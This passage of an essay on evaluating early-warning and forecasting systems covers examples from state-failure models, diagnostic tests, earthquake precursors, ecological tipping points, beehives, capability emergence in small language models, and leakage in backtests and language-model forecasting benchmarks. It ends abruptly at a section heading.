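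The same thing happens to a model that produces probabilities. In 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force, whose members were academics working as consultants to the CIA, to forecast civil wars, genocides and other collapses of state authority. The group collected every state failure it could find but, to save work, only a random sample of cases without one. States therefore fail more often in the sample than in the world, and without a correction, a model fitted to it gives probabilities of failure that are too high.

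*Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) found that the task force had not corrected for this, that its probabilities were too large, and that its claims about forecasting performance were exaggerated. *State Failure* (King, 2005) gives two examples. The task force put the chance of failure at 72% for Brazil and 45% for Somalia, but its own model, correctly interpreted, gave 11% and 4%.

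For the usual kind of model, a logistic regression, the standard correction takes one line:

corrected odds = reported odds × (real odds of a failure / odds of a failure in the sample)

Brazil's odds fell from 2.6 (0.72/0.28) to 0.12 (0.11/0.89), and Somalia's odds fell from 0.82 to 0.04, both by a factor of about 20. A correction of that size would be right if, for example, the sample had one failure for every three quiet cases and the world had one for every sixty.

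The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, so the ranking stays the same, with Brazil still above Somalia. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't change either, and a reader who looked only at the AUC would have no reason to suspect an error. But the correction lowers Brazil's estimated probability of collapse from 72% to 11%, a difference that would matter a good deal to an official deciding whether to prepare for it.

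King and Zeng did not object to the sampling itself. They called the task force's data the best in existence and said the corrections were easy to make but had very large effects. They then used better statistical methods, including neural networks, to forecast more accurately than even the corrected models. Kennedy writes in *Making useful conflict predictions* (2015) that researchers have used this kind of sampling since 2001 because state failures are rare.

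### Clear cases and healthy controls

Adjusting for the base rate works only if the quiet cases in the sample are representative of all quiet cases. The task force chose its quiet cases at random. Developers who instead use whichever quiet periods have good records may end up with unusually calm ones, and no base-rate adjustment will correct that bias.

Medical researchers have measured how much the choice of cases matters. They often first try a new diagnostic test on patients who definitely have the disease and on healthy volunteers. In a clinic, doctors need the test for less clear cases, such as patients with early disease or a different illness that causes the same symptoms.

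Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) compared 218 evaluations of medical tests from 184 studies in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that compared patients already known to have the disease with a separate control group gave ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of ordinary clinical patients.

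The system with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has an odds ratio of 9 / (1/9), or 81. If the developer tested it only on obvious crises and calm periods, and the medical factor of 3 applied, the real ratio would be 27. If the two kinds of error stayed balanced, that would mean a sensitivity of about 84% and a false alarm rate of about 16%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would drop from 8.3% to 5%. The factor may differ outside medicine, but the mechanism is the same. A banking alarm has to distinguish a crisis from a run on one bank that ends within a week, and a test against calm years doesn't measure whether it can.

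In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise with 487 studies. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as the others, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result on its own could be chance. The estimate for studies that collected data retrospectively is smaller but more precise, at 1.6 times (1.1 to 2.2). Selection also had an effect in the other direction, as studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had odds ratios only half as high as studies that chose patients by their symptoms.

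Controls can also differ from cases in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed machine learning models that detect COVID-19 from chest images, and found that some developers had used scans of children aged one to five as controls. Since the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, a model could do well by telling children from adults. Similarly, if an early warning system's crisis records came from official inquiries and its quiet records from routine reports, the system could do well by telling inquiries from routine reports.

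### Figures that nobody had at the time

A record that is complete today may have been incomplete or wrong when the warning was due. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It revised that figure to 6.2% a month later, and to 8.9% by July 2011. A rule that raises an alarm when output shrinks at an annual rate of more than 5% flags that quarter at once if tested on today's figures, but at the time it would not have raised an alarm until the second estimate.

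Some indicators change even if nobody revises the figures they come from. Bank regulators watch the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between the ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, treats a gap above 2 percentage points as a signal to start building up extra capital, and the requirement reaches its maximum at 10 points.

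The difficult part is estimating the trend. Suppose credit rises from 100% of GDP to 120% over five years, in steps of 5 points, then a crisis begins and credit falls back to 100% in equal steps over the next four years. A straight line fitted to the first five years passes through every point, so the gap just before the crisis is zero. A line fitted to all nine years is flat at 108.9%, which puts the same gap at 11.1 points, above the level at which the Basel requirement reaches its maximum.

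Every credit figure is the same in both calculations. The second economist's trend is lower because credit collapsed after the crisis, so the indicator partly measures the consequences of the crisis it seems to predict.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the credit and GDP figures. They also estimated that a regulator acting on a mismeasured gap could wrongly curtail a large volume of lending.

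A developer can avoid both problems by calculating the trend at each date from earlier data only, as the Basel guidance does, and by using the figures as agencies first published them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of old releases for many American series. Many countries have no such archive, so requiring original figures leaves only well-documented countries in the test, which is the first problem described in this section.

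### The GPS signal before large earthquakes

For decades, seismologists have looked for a signal that reliably comes before large earthquakes. In July 2023, Bletery and Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults start to slip, slowly and then faster, about two hours before they rupture. Other researchers soon challenged the result, and Bletery and Nocquet re-examined their evidence in response in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024).

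They began with GPS stations that record their own position every five minutes. For each of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, they took the stations within 500 km and their records from the 48 hours before the rupture, 3,026 records in all. They calculated which way, and how far, each station should move if the fault began to slip at the point where the earthquake later started. Then they compared this with the station's actual movement and added up the results:

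S(t) = sum over all stations and earthquakes of (measured movement · expected movement) / noise²

The dot product of the two arrows is positive if the station moved in the expected direction, negative if it moved in the opposite direction, and zero if it moved at right angles. A single station is far too noisy to show slow slip, but if the slip is real, thousands of small positive terms should add up while the noise cancels.

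The sum fluctuated for 46 hours and then rose in the last two. After smoothing over 1 hour 50 minutes, its final value was 1.82 times the highest value in the preceding 46 hours. Bletery and Nocquet applied the same procedure to 100,000 random combinations of times without a large earthquake. The final value exceeded the earlier values by as large a ratio in 0.3% of the combinations, and in 0.03% of the combinations the sum also rose as steadily at the end.

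The researchers filtered the earthquakes in several ways. The published code, *Scripts to reproduce the results of "The precursory phase of large earthquakes"* (2023), starts with every earthquake shallower than 60 km in a global catalog from 2000 to 2020. A map caption that Schreiber (2023) reproduces in *Potential earthquake precursor discovered through GPS measurements* specifies records "with no gap and no noticeable foreshock". The researchers also left out four earthquakes because the combined records showed obvious jumps.

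These are sensible filters for finding a faint signal, but they leave a sample dominated by well-monitored places. An earthquake with hundreds of nearby stations counts for far more in the sum than one with three. By Bletery and Nocquet's figures, ten of the 90 earthquakes carry 71% of the weight. All ten happened between 2010 and 2016, and five were in Japan. The 2010 Baja California earthquake alone carries 19%. With weights this uneven, the 90 earthquakes average out noise no better than about 14 equally weighted ones would (one divided by the sum of the squared shares).

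Removing any single earthquake leaves the general shape of the result intact, but removing the three with the most weight greatly weakens the signal. Bletery and Nocquet point out that those three are also the best recorded, so a real signal should be clearest in them. That is true, but the other 87 earthquakes still provide little independent support.

#### Noise that stations share

The main objection came from Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, who reran the analysis within days using the published data and code. When they removed the noise common to most stations in a network, the two-hour signal disappeared (Owen 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*).

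Shared noise is a problem because averaging doesn't reduce it. If 355 stations each have an independent error of 5 mm, the error of their average is 5 / √355, or about 0.3 mm. But if something like a misjudged satellite orbit adds the same 1 mm error at every station, that 1 mm remains in the average no matter how many stations there are. When an earthquake starts offshore, the stations on land are all on one side of it and should move in roughly the same direction, so a shared drift in that direction looks just like slip.

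Bletery and Nocquet confirmed the finding. They took the 31 earthquakes that had at least ten stations more than 200 km away, averaged the movement of the distant stations, and subtracted it from all the records. The signal disappeared, and a similar one appeared when they analyzed the subtracted part by itself.

They argue that the subtraction may also remove real slip. To test this, they added an artificial slip signal to records from a day earlier and applied the same correction. The artificial signal also vanished, and it reappeared in the part they had subtracted, so the disappearance of the original signal doesn't prove that it was noise. But the outcome depended heavily on which hours they used as background noise, which weakens their defense. They report that with other hours, the correction generally made the artificial signal easier to see.

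Bletery and Nocquet also checked whether the signal depends on the location of the coming earthquake, as it should if it comes from real slip. They shuffled the expected movements among the stations around each earthquake, which keeps the shared noise but scrambles the geometry. The shuffled data typically still gave a final value 1.23 times the earlier maximum, and they accept that shared noise may account for a significant part of the signal. In 6.5% of the shuffles, the signal was at least as strong as the real one. When they moved the assumed sources across a grid, the signal was strongest at the true locations.

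The 6.5% seems to me more useful than the 0.03%. The 0.03% combines two measures, and Bletery and Nocquet now think the second, how steadily the curve rises, is probably not a good one, because it changes drastically with the smoothing window. Without that measure, the probability is 0.3%, or about 1 in 300. They also call their window of 1 hour 50 minutes arbitrary. A 1 in 300 coincidence is still unusual, but it is less surprising if other windows and measures could have produced a publishable result.

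The researchers fully withdrew one claim from the first paper, that an oscillation before the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 was a possible precursor. They now attribute the oscillation to shared noise.

#### Later earthquakes

Bletery and Nocquet then added 19 earthquakes, bringing the total to 109, and the ratio of the final value to the earlier maximum rose from 1.82 to 2.1. This is better evidence than another analysis of the same 90 would be, because they had chosen the method before adding the new data. But the new ratio still includes the original 90, so a separate result for the 19 new earthquakes would be a cleaner test. They also removed one station near the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan because its effect depended too much on the exact starting point, though this hardly mattered, since the ratio is 2.06 with the station included.

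In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied one of the new earthquakes on its own, the magnitude 7.8 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in February 2023. GNSS means GPS and similar satellite systems. Using 24 stations and Bletery and Nocquet's method, they found what looked like an excellent precursor. The signal's final value was 3.67 times its earlier maximum, a higher ratio than in any of 192 comparisons with other times. The signal was strongest where the earthquake actually started, and it remained after they removed shared noise.

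The earthquake struck at 01:17 Universal Time, and researchers commonly process GPS data one calendar day at a time, which can produce a jump in the position at midnight. When Wang and colleagues processed the 48 hours continuously, the signal disappeared. It was an artifact of splitting the data by day, even though it had passed checks of timing and location much like those in the global study.

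This doesn't refute the global result, because a midnight jump would fall inside the critical period only for earthquakes in the first two hours of the day. Only about one in twelve happens then, and this earthquake has little weight in the total of 109. Wang and colleagues suggest that such jumps may have affected some of the others. Bletery and Nocquet still consider slow slip more likely than noise, but accept that their tests are inconclusive. They hope that other groups will process the data independently and that future earthquakes will settle the question.

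Even if the slip is real, it may be useless for warnings. The seismologist Lucy Jones objects in Scientific American's *Subtle Movements That Precede Earthquakes Raise Questions about Predicting Disaster*, "Their analysis requires knowing the main shock." The method uses the time, place and direction of the rupture to decide which movements to add up, and someone monitoring a fault doesn't know these before the earthquake. Bletery estimates that detecting the slip on a single fault would take sensors at least 100 times as sensitive as today's.

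Suppose such sensors existed and caught every large earthquake, with a false alarm rate of only 0.03% for each two-hour period. A century has about 438,000 of these periods, so on a fault that produces one large earthquake a century, the sensors would give about 130 false alarms for every earthquake.

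## Experiments in which the truth is known

The argument over the GPS signal is hard to settle because nobody can see whether those faults slipped in the two hours before the earthquakes. In a simulation or a controlled experiment, researchers know what was happening because they arranged it. They can also run the warning system on cases in which no event is coming and count the false alarms.

### Why variance should rise before a collapse

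Many of the warning signs ecologists use are based on critical slowing down. A lake or a fish population normally recovers after a disturbance, but as it approaches a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and recovery takes longer. Successive measurements then become more alike, and the effects of disturbances add up to larger swings.

In the simplest model, the pull is proportional to the distance from normal. If r is the recovery rate and σ the strength of the random disturbances, then

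- variance = σ² / 2r
- correlation between measurements one time step apart = e^(−r)

If the recovery rate r falls from 1 to 0.1 per week, the variance rises tenfold and the week-to-week correlation (lag-1 autocorrelation) rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Ecologists like these signs because looking for them doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the lake.

The effect occurs in living things as well as in mathematical models. Dai (2012) found that fluctuations in replicate yeast populations became larger and lasted longer near a tipping point.

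Researchers usually judge whether variance is rising by calculating it in a window that slides along the record and scoring the trend with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of variance values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the values 2, 3, 5, 4 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

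The usual significance test for tau is misleading here because it assumes that the readings are independent. Neighboring windows share most of their data, so one chance fluctuation can affect a long run of readings. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, note that any sufficiently large record will pass the test, with or without a real signal. They also criticize researchers for testing warning signs mainly on systems already known to be approaching a transition, which leaves the false alarm rate unknown.

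### Populations that collapse by chance

Their paper on the prosecutor's fallacy supplies some of the missing cases. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population whose birth and death rules never change, so nothing about its situation gets worse. Boettiger (2013), in *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations*, gives the code for a later version of the experiment. With n animals, the average numbers of births and deaths per unit of time are

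- births: 500n² / (n² + 200²)
- deaths: 0.5n + 180

Births and deaths are equal at about 500 animals and again at about 250. Between those numbers, births exceed deaths and the population tends to grow back toward 500. Below 250, deaths exceed births and the population declines toward extinction.

Individual births and deaths are random, so a long enough run of bad luck can take the population from 500 to below 250. This happened in 266 simulations, apparently out of 20,000. The preprint gives the total as both 20,000 and 1,000, but the larger figure fits its introduction, which puts such collapses at 1% of simulations, and Boettiger's later code, which runs 20 batches of 1,000.

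Boettiger and Hastings calculated tau for variance and autocorrelation in the data from just before each collapse and compared the results with those for simulations in general. The collapsed populations had noticeably more positive values, although none of them had been approaching a tipping point.

This happens because the pull toward 500 never stops, so a population is extremely unlikely to drift slowly down to 250 by chance. Those that get there mostly fall fast, with few reversals. Many steps in the same direction raise the autocorrelation, and leaving the usual range raises the variance.

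According to *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), the wait for a chance collapse grows as exp(L²/σ²), where L is the distance to the boundary, while the duration of the collapse grows only as log(L/σ). Chance collapses are therefore rare and abrupt. If L increases from 2σ to 4σ, the wait becomes about 160,000 times as long, but the collapse takes only twice as long.

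Boettiger and Hastings wrote the 2013 paper in reply to Drake, who had argued that if variance also rises before chance collapses, it might be used to forecast them, which ecologists had thought impossible. They repeated the analysis on a model that has only one stable state and so can't collapse. They picked out the simulations that strayed about 3.6 standard deviations below normal and found the same rise in variance and autocorrelation. This rise accompanies any large fluctuation, including those that end harmlessly.

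Drake's argument is still partly right, because a population that has dropped from 500 to 300 is in more danger than before. But a manager can see that from the count, without calculating a variance. The fall is also fast, so there is little time to act.

The result depends on how frequent the population measurements are. In Boettiger's February 2012 notebook entry *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, 129 of 1,000 simulated populations collapsed, and their tau values looked no different from those of the survivors. The measurements were too far apart to capture the fall. Four days later, in *finer sampling in prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger reported that more frequent measurements produced the false warnings, most strongly for variance.

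Boettiger and Hastings arrived at their demonstration by trying more than one design. They claim only that selection on the outcome can create false warnings, and one working example is enough to establish that. Trying other designs would matter a lot if they claimed that historical records usually mislead. A fishery with one count a year, for example, might not have the problem.

They also tried a different way of detecting deterioration. Instead of looking for a trend in variance, they fitted an equation in which a parameter that controls the recovery rate changes steadily over time:

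r(t) = r₀ − m × t

The system is stable if m is zero and moving toward a tipping point if m is positive. The estimate of m stayed flat for all 266 collapsed populations, correctly showing no deterioration. This is probably because the equation fits one gradual decline to the whole record, and a short fall at the end does not match that pattern. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the method is "not immune" to the problem. The method also assumes a particular kind of tipping point, so it may fail on a system that collapses differently.

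Besides chance collapses, false alarms can come from systems that have no tipping point. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of such systems that always show the warning signs. False alarms also occur in real financial markets. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016) reports that variability rose before every known crash in its data, but that seven strong rises were not followed by a crash.

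### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the same warning signs on real honeybee colonies, some of which survived. In summer, bees keep the inside of the hive near 35°C, so a weakening colony might lose control of its temperature before it dies. Using a temperature probe is also much cheaper than opening the hive at night to count bees.

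The data came from an experiment in northern Italy in 2018. Researchers set up two groups of five hives, 4 km apart, and treated one group against *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite that kills colonies. They left the other group to become infested. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. All five treated colonies survived the winter. Four of the five infested colonies died.

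Proverbio and colleagues first checked whether the warning signs should appear in theory by analyzing three published models of a bee colony. All three have a tipping point with critical slowing down as the death rate of foraging bees rises. They then simulated one of the models. A year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant trend. Significant trends appeared only with about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates, or about 44 years in total.

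In the real hives, variance and autocorrelation often rose before a colony died, but they also rose in colonies that survived. Here are the AUCs, calculated from daily average temperatures and from the original 20-minute readings:

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
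| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |

The plain mean did best in both columns, though it requires no theory of tipping points. The daily minimum, which an earlier study had found promising, did no better than guessing.

An AUC of 0.32 is worse than guessing, so a developer might reverse the rule and treat *falling* variance as the warning. The reversed rule would score 0.68, the best in the table, but 0.47 on the 20-minute readings from the same hives in the same months.

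Ten hives are too few to rank these indicators. If each hive had a single score, with four dead colonies and six survivors, the AUC of a useless indicator would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2. Every figure in the table is within 0.2 of 0.5. An indicator with a true AUC of 0.7 could easily score 0.53 on ten hives, but one with a true AUC of 0.95 almost certainly would not. The experiment is good evidence against a near-perfect indicator but weak evidence against a moderately useful one.

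All the infested hives were also at one site and all the treated hives at another. If an indicator had separated the two groups well, the researchers would have had trouble telling whether it had detected approaching collapse, the mites, or some difference between the sites.

The number of false alarms is easier to interpret. Proverbio and colleagues took the best indicator, mean temperature, and set its alarm threshold using the same ten hives they tested it on, which should make it look more accurate than it would on new hives. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm came on in all four colonies that died and all six that survived. With the daily averages, it came on in two of the four that died and all six that survived.

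A developer with temperature records only from the dead colonies could have reported "four of four" from the 20-minute readings. With the survivors included, precision is 4 out of 10, the same as the share of colonies that died, so the alarm gave no information about which colonies would die.

The season probably explains much of this. Hive temperatures drop as winter approaches, and nearly all the hives, healthy or not, showed an abrupt change around mid-October. All ten hives went through the same autumn, so they are not ten independent tests of the alarm.

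Proverbio and colleagues suggest that a warning some weeks ahead could help beekeepers even if it is often wrong. The timing of the alarms somewhat supports this. In the 20-minute data, the two earliest alarms, on August 24 and September 14, both came from colonies that died. But the next, on September 15, came from a colony that survived, and it would take many more hives to find out whether early alarms predict a colony's death.

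### Training runs in which an ability cannot appear

Researchers who train small language models can come close to producing a hundred identical models with the outcome for half of them fixed in advance, which bee researchers can't easily do with hives. Howe (2026) used this approach in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* to test forecasts of when a model would acquire a particular ability.

A language model learns over thousands of training steps, each of which slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Some abilities appear suddenly during training. Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. If a text mentions "Ada Birch" and later "Ada" again, a model with this ability can predict "Birch".

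Induction depends on two attention heads, which are model components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The first, a previous-token head, gives each word a record of the word before it, so "Birch" carries the record "Ada". The second, an induction head, uses these records to find what followed "Ada" last time. Since the induction head relies on these records, the formation of a previous-token head should be a precursor of induction.

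Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random starting point. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a measure of the previous-token head reached 0.10. The median lead time before induction appeared was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. Models with earlier alarms also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

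A rule based on training loss, the model's average prediction error, achieved the same rank correlation, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and by then the ability was already appearing. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone and acknowledges that this was a mistake, because a rule that only detects the event as it happens can still rank the runs perfectly.

To measure false alarms, Howe set up 15 training runs in which induction could not form. Ten used the same artificial language with the repeated passages removed, so the models had nothing to learn induction from. Five used models with only one layer, too few for the two-step mechanism. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

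#### Testing a frozen rule

Howe used half of the original 30 runs to work out how long induction usually takes to appear after the alarm, and the resulting intervals were correct for all of the other 15. Howe then fixed the rule that induction will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before training new models to test it.

The first test used a wider model and a language with less repetition, and the interval was right in all 10 runs. The second used the original model and a different artificial language, and the interval was right in 9 of 10 runs. Each test also included three runs in which induction could not form, and none of these six runs set off the alarm.

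Howe's intervals were right in 19 of 20 new runs, much better than a simple reference forecast. Induction appeared over a range of 1,750 steps in the original models, so a fixed guess of one 300-step interval would have been right about 17% of the time if the events were evenly spread. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of Howe's method is 75% to nearly 100%.

Passing the two blind tests also depended on which settings Howe changed, and those happened to have little effect on the gap between alarm and event. In a later experiment, halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each step's adjustments, made the gap 2.27 times as long. The median gap would then be about 2,200 steps, and the frozen interval would have ended more than 1,000 steps too early.

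Howe searched 80 runs for a rule that would still work after such changes, and found that the alarm typically comes when about 84% of the time to the event has passed. The new rule multiplies the time of the alarm by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the start and end of the interval. Howe also fixed this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, where it was right in 5 of 5 runs.

The new rule is valid more widely but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the first rule gives an interval of 300 steps and the new one gives 1,375. That isn't much narrower than the 1,750-step range of the original 30 models, so for those models the new rule is only a little better than a fixed guess.

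#### Harder negative cases

Howe expected the previous-token head to form even in the runs without repeated passages, and to cause false alarms there. It didn't form, because the current word alone was enough to predict the next one in that artificial language. Those runs were therefore easy cases, like the healthy volunteers in early studies of a medical test.

Howe designed a language in which the next word depends partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not induction can form. In 10 new runs in this language with induction blocked, the alarm came on every time, as early as step 650. The same rule had a false alarm rate of 100% on these runs, compared with 0% on another set of negative cases.

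Howe had already specified a stricter alarm, which required both the previous-token head and early signs of copying in the model's output to appear at the same check. It stayed off in all 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs where induction could form, it came on a median of 1,900 steps before induction formed, and in exactly the right order.

Howe calls the false alarm rate "certified" after the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. By the rule of three that doctors use for complications, the true rate could still be as high as 9%, even for new runs of the same kinds. The 33 runs set no such limit for other kinds of blocked run, as the difference between the two languages shows. Howe disclosed that two earlier designs for the harder language had failed, so finding a difficult negative case also took some searching.

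#### Signals that failed a second test

Howe also describes warning signals that came from 466 earlier training runs and looked strong until new runs showed otherwise. The earlier runs were on grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right.

One signal, based on patterns in the model's internal activity, gave 34,200 steps of warning in the first validation. Howe then registered a confirmation test with fresh runs, and the signal raised false alarms in runs where the model could not learn the general rule. The signal mostly detected whether Howe had intervened in a run, which in the first data had coincided with whether the model was about to improve.

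Another signal was the weight norm, the overall size of the model's internal numbers. It worked well as a forecast on ordinary runs, but its median lead time fell to zero when Howe intervened to hold the norm at unusual values. A more complex forecaster combined several measurements and, on ordinary runs, gave 10,400 steps of warning with a low false alarm rate. It failed under the same interventions, which changed the measurements that had helped it avoid false alarms.

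In arithmetic tasks, Howe found no forecaster that could keep the false alarm rate below 5%. Models that would never learn the general rule showed more apparent progress than successful models did before their breakthrough. Without these blocked runs for comparison, the apparent progress before a breakthrough would have looked like an excellent warning sign.

#### From two-layer models to large ones

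All the blind tests concern one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe ran the project on a single consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before the runs but did not register them with an independent body.

There is some evidence that the precursor exists in larger models. Howe examined saved training stages of seven publicly released models from three families, and in every family the previous-token head formed before induction. But public releases usually include only one run for each set of training choices. The five models in the Pythia family all acquired induction at about the same point in training, so they can't show whether the alarm would distinguish early runs from late ones.

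Two further obstacles apply to the largest models. Developers usually train such a model only once, so they have no blocked copies on which to measure false alarms. Howe suggests that developers train blocked models at their own scale, which would be possible in principle but expensive. Forecasters also need to know what to watch. Researchers had already worked out how induction forms before Howe started, but most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor.

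### From the experiment to the field

Controlled experiments can show that something can happen, and why, more firmly than an archive of famous collapses usually can. Boettiger and Hastings held every parameter constant, so a decline in the population's condition can't explain the rising variance. Howe removed only the repeated passages from a language, so we know why induction was absent.

The false alarm rate in an experiment, however, depends on which negative cases the experimenter thought to include. The 266 simulated collapses were all due to chance, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the collapses in a real fisheries archive were due to chance. Sensor faults, bad weather and changes in management may also raise the variance of a field record. In the bee data, some abrupt changes in the indicators fell on days when researchers had adjusted the sensors.

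The mechanism itself may also be missing in the field. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that even fairly simple ecological models can collapse without showing the most common warning signs. Predicting whether the signs will appear requires detailed knowledge of the approaching tipping point, which is often available only after the collapse. Proverbio and colleagues cite a study of real lakes, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023), as one of two suggesting that several well-known ecological and climate shifts may not have been tipping points of the relevant kind.

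*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* (2017) found no warning signs in two species of forest bird. In a simulation, the researcher could check whether the population later collapsed. For a manager watching the living birds, the absence of a signal could mean that no collapse was coming, that the record was too short to reveal one, or that these birds would collapse without showing the signs.

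## Backtests that let the future in

Developers can't run controlled experiments on famine, so they have to test a famine alarm on the historical record. The most careful way to do this is a backtest, which goes through the record in order and gives the system only what people knew at each date.

Suppose a developer has records from 1970 to 2020 for 50 countries and wants to test an alarm that should come on up to two years before a banking crisis. The developer first sets a cut-off date, say January 1990, fits the system to earlier data, and records an alarm or no alarm for each country. The developer then moves the cut-off to January 1991, refits the system with another year of data, and repeats this each year until January 2019. The developer compares the 1,500 forecasts with what happened only after recording them all.

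At a crisis rate of 2% a year, those forecasts cover about 30 crises and more than 1,400 quiet cases. The developer didn't pick any of them, so the test can measure the false alarm rate and the precision at the real base rate. Each forecast also covers only years after the data used to make it. A random split of the years would not ensure this, because the system could train on 2009 and be tested on 2008.

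Even a moving cut-off can let later information into a backtest. If a model predicts crises within two years, a forecast made in January 1990 can use training examples only up to January 1988, because the two-year window for later examples is still open. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends such a gap, called an embargo. It also recommends using documents that were available at the time of each decision and comparing results with naive forecasts. Even with this gap, the developer knows about the 2008 crisis, and today's economic figures include later revisions.

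### Leakage in civil-war prediction

Leakage occurs when a system receives information about the outcome during a test that is supposed to hide it. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update.

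The two researchers suspect that the true number is far higher. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they point out that systematic reviews in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. The share varies a lot, though. On the Princeton list, a review of models that predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Only four of the 41 reviews on the list mention leakage from later dates. The reviews more often found that researchers had no separate test data or had prepared the training and test data together.

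Preparing training and test data together misled researchers who predict civil wars. Their datasets have many gaps, which they fill with estimates based on the other entries. Suppose a country's income figure is missing for the year a war began. A procedure that uses the whole dataset, including the list of wars, may fill the gap with a value typical of war years. A model tested on that war would then be using information that nobody could have had in advance.

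Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on civil-war prediction. Four of them reported that complex machine learning models outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but all four had leakage. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in their training and test data together. The papers by Colaresi and Mahmood and by Wang wrongly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in. Kaufman and colleagues included variables that were proxies for the outcome.

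Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four cases. Complex models may still predict civil wars better, but these papers are no longer evidence that they do. Readers could not have found the errors from the text of the papers, because finding them took a detailed review of the code.

### Asking a language model to forecast the past

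Backtests of language models can leak information in new ways, because a model's training text may describe the events in the test. To run such a backtest, researchers collect questions whose answers are now known, choose a date before each answer came out, and ask the model for a probability. Often the model can also search for web pages from before that date.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows that a question alone can reveal its answer. If a time traveler from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, since nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues has the same problem. It contains only questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, so when one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the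 answer must be yes.

At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset resolved early and so need no forecasting, according to Paleka and colleagues. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% are trivial for someone who knows when they resolved. A forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25, so a model that works out the answers to 10% of the questions, instead of forecasting 50% on them, lowers its average score by 0.025. That is more than the 0.017 gap between the best language models and top human forecasters reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Testers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

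Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues, is whether a body would be found in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this before someone found the body. Dai and colleagues also wrote altered versions of questions so that some would have the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer the dataset's yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy. They estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific to have been asked in advance, though they call this a subjective judgment.

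#### Search results from the wrong year

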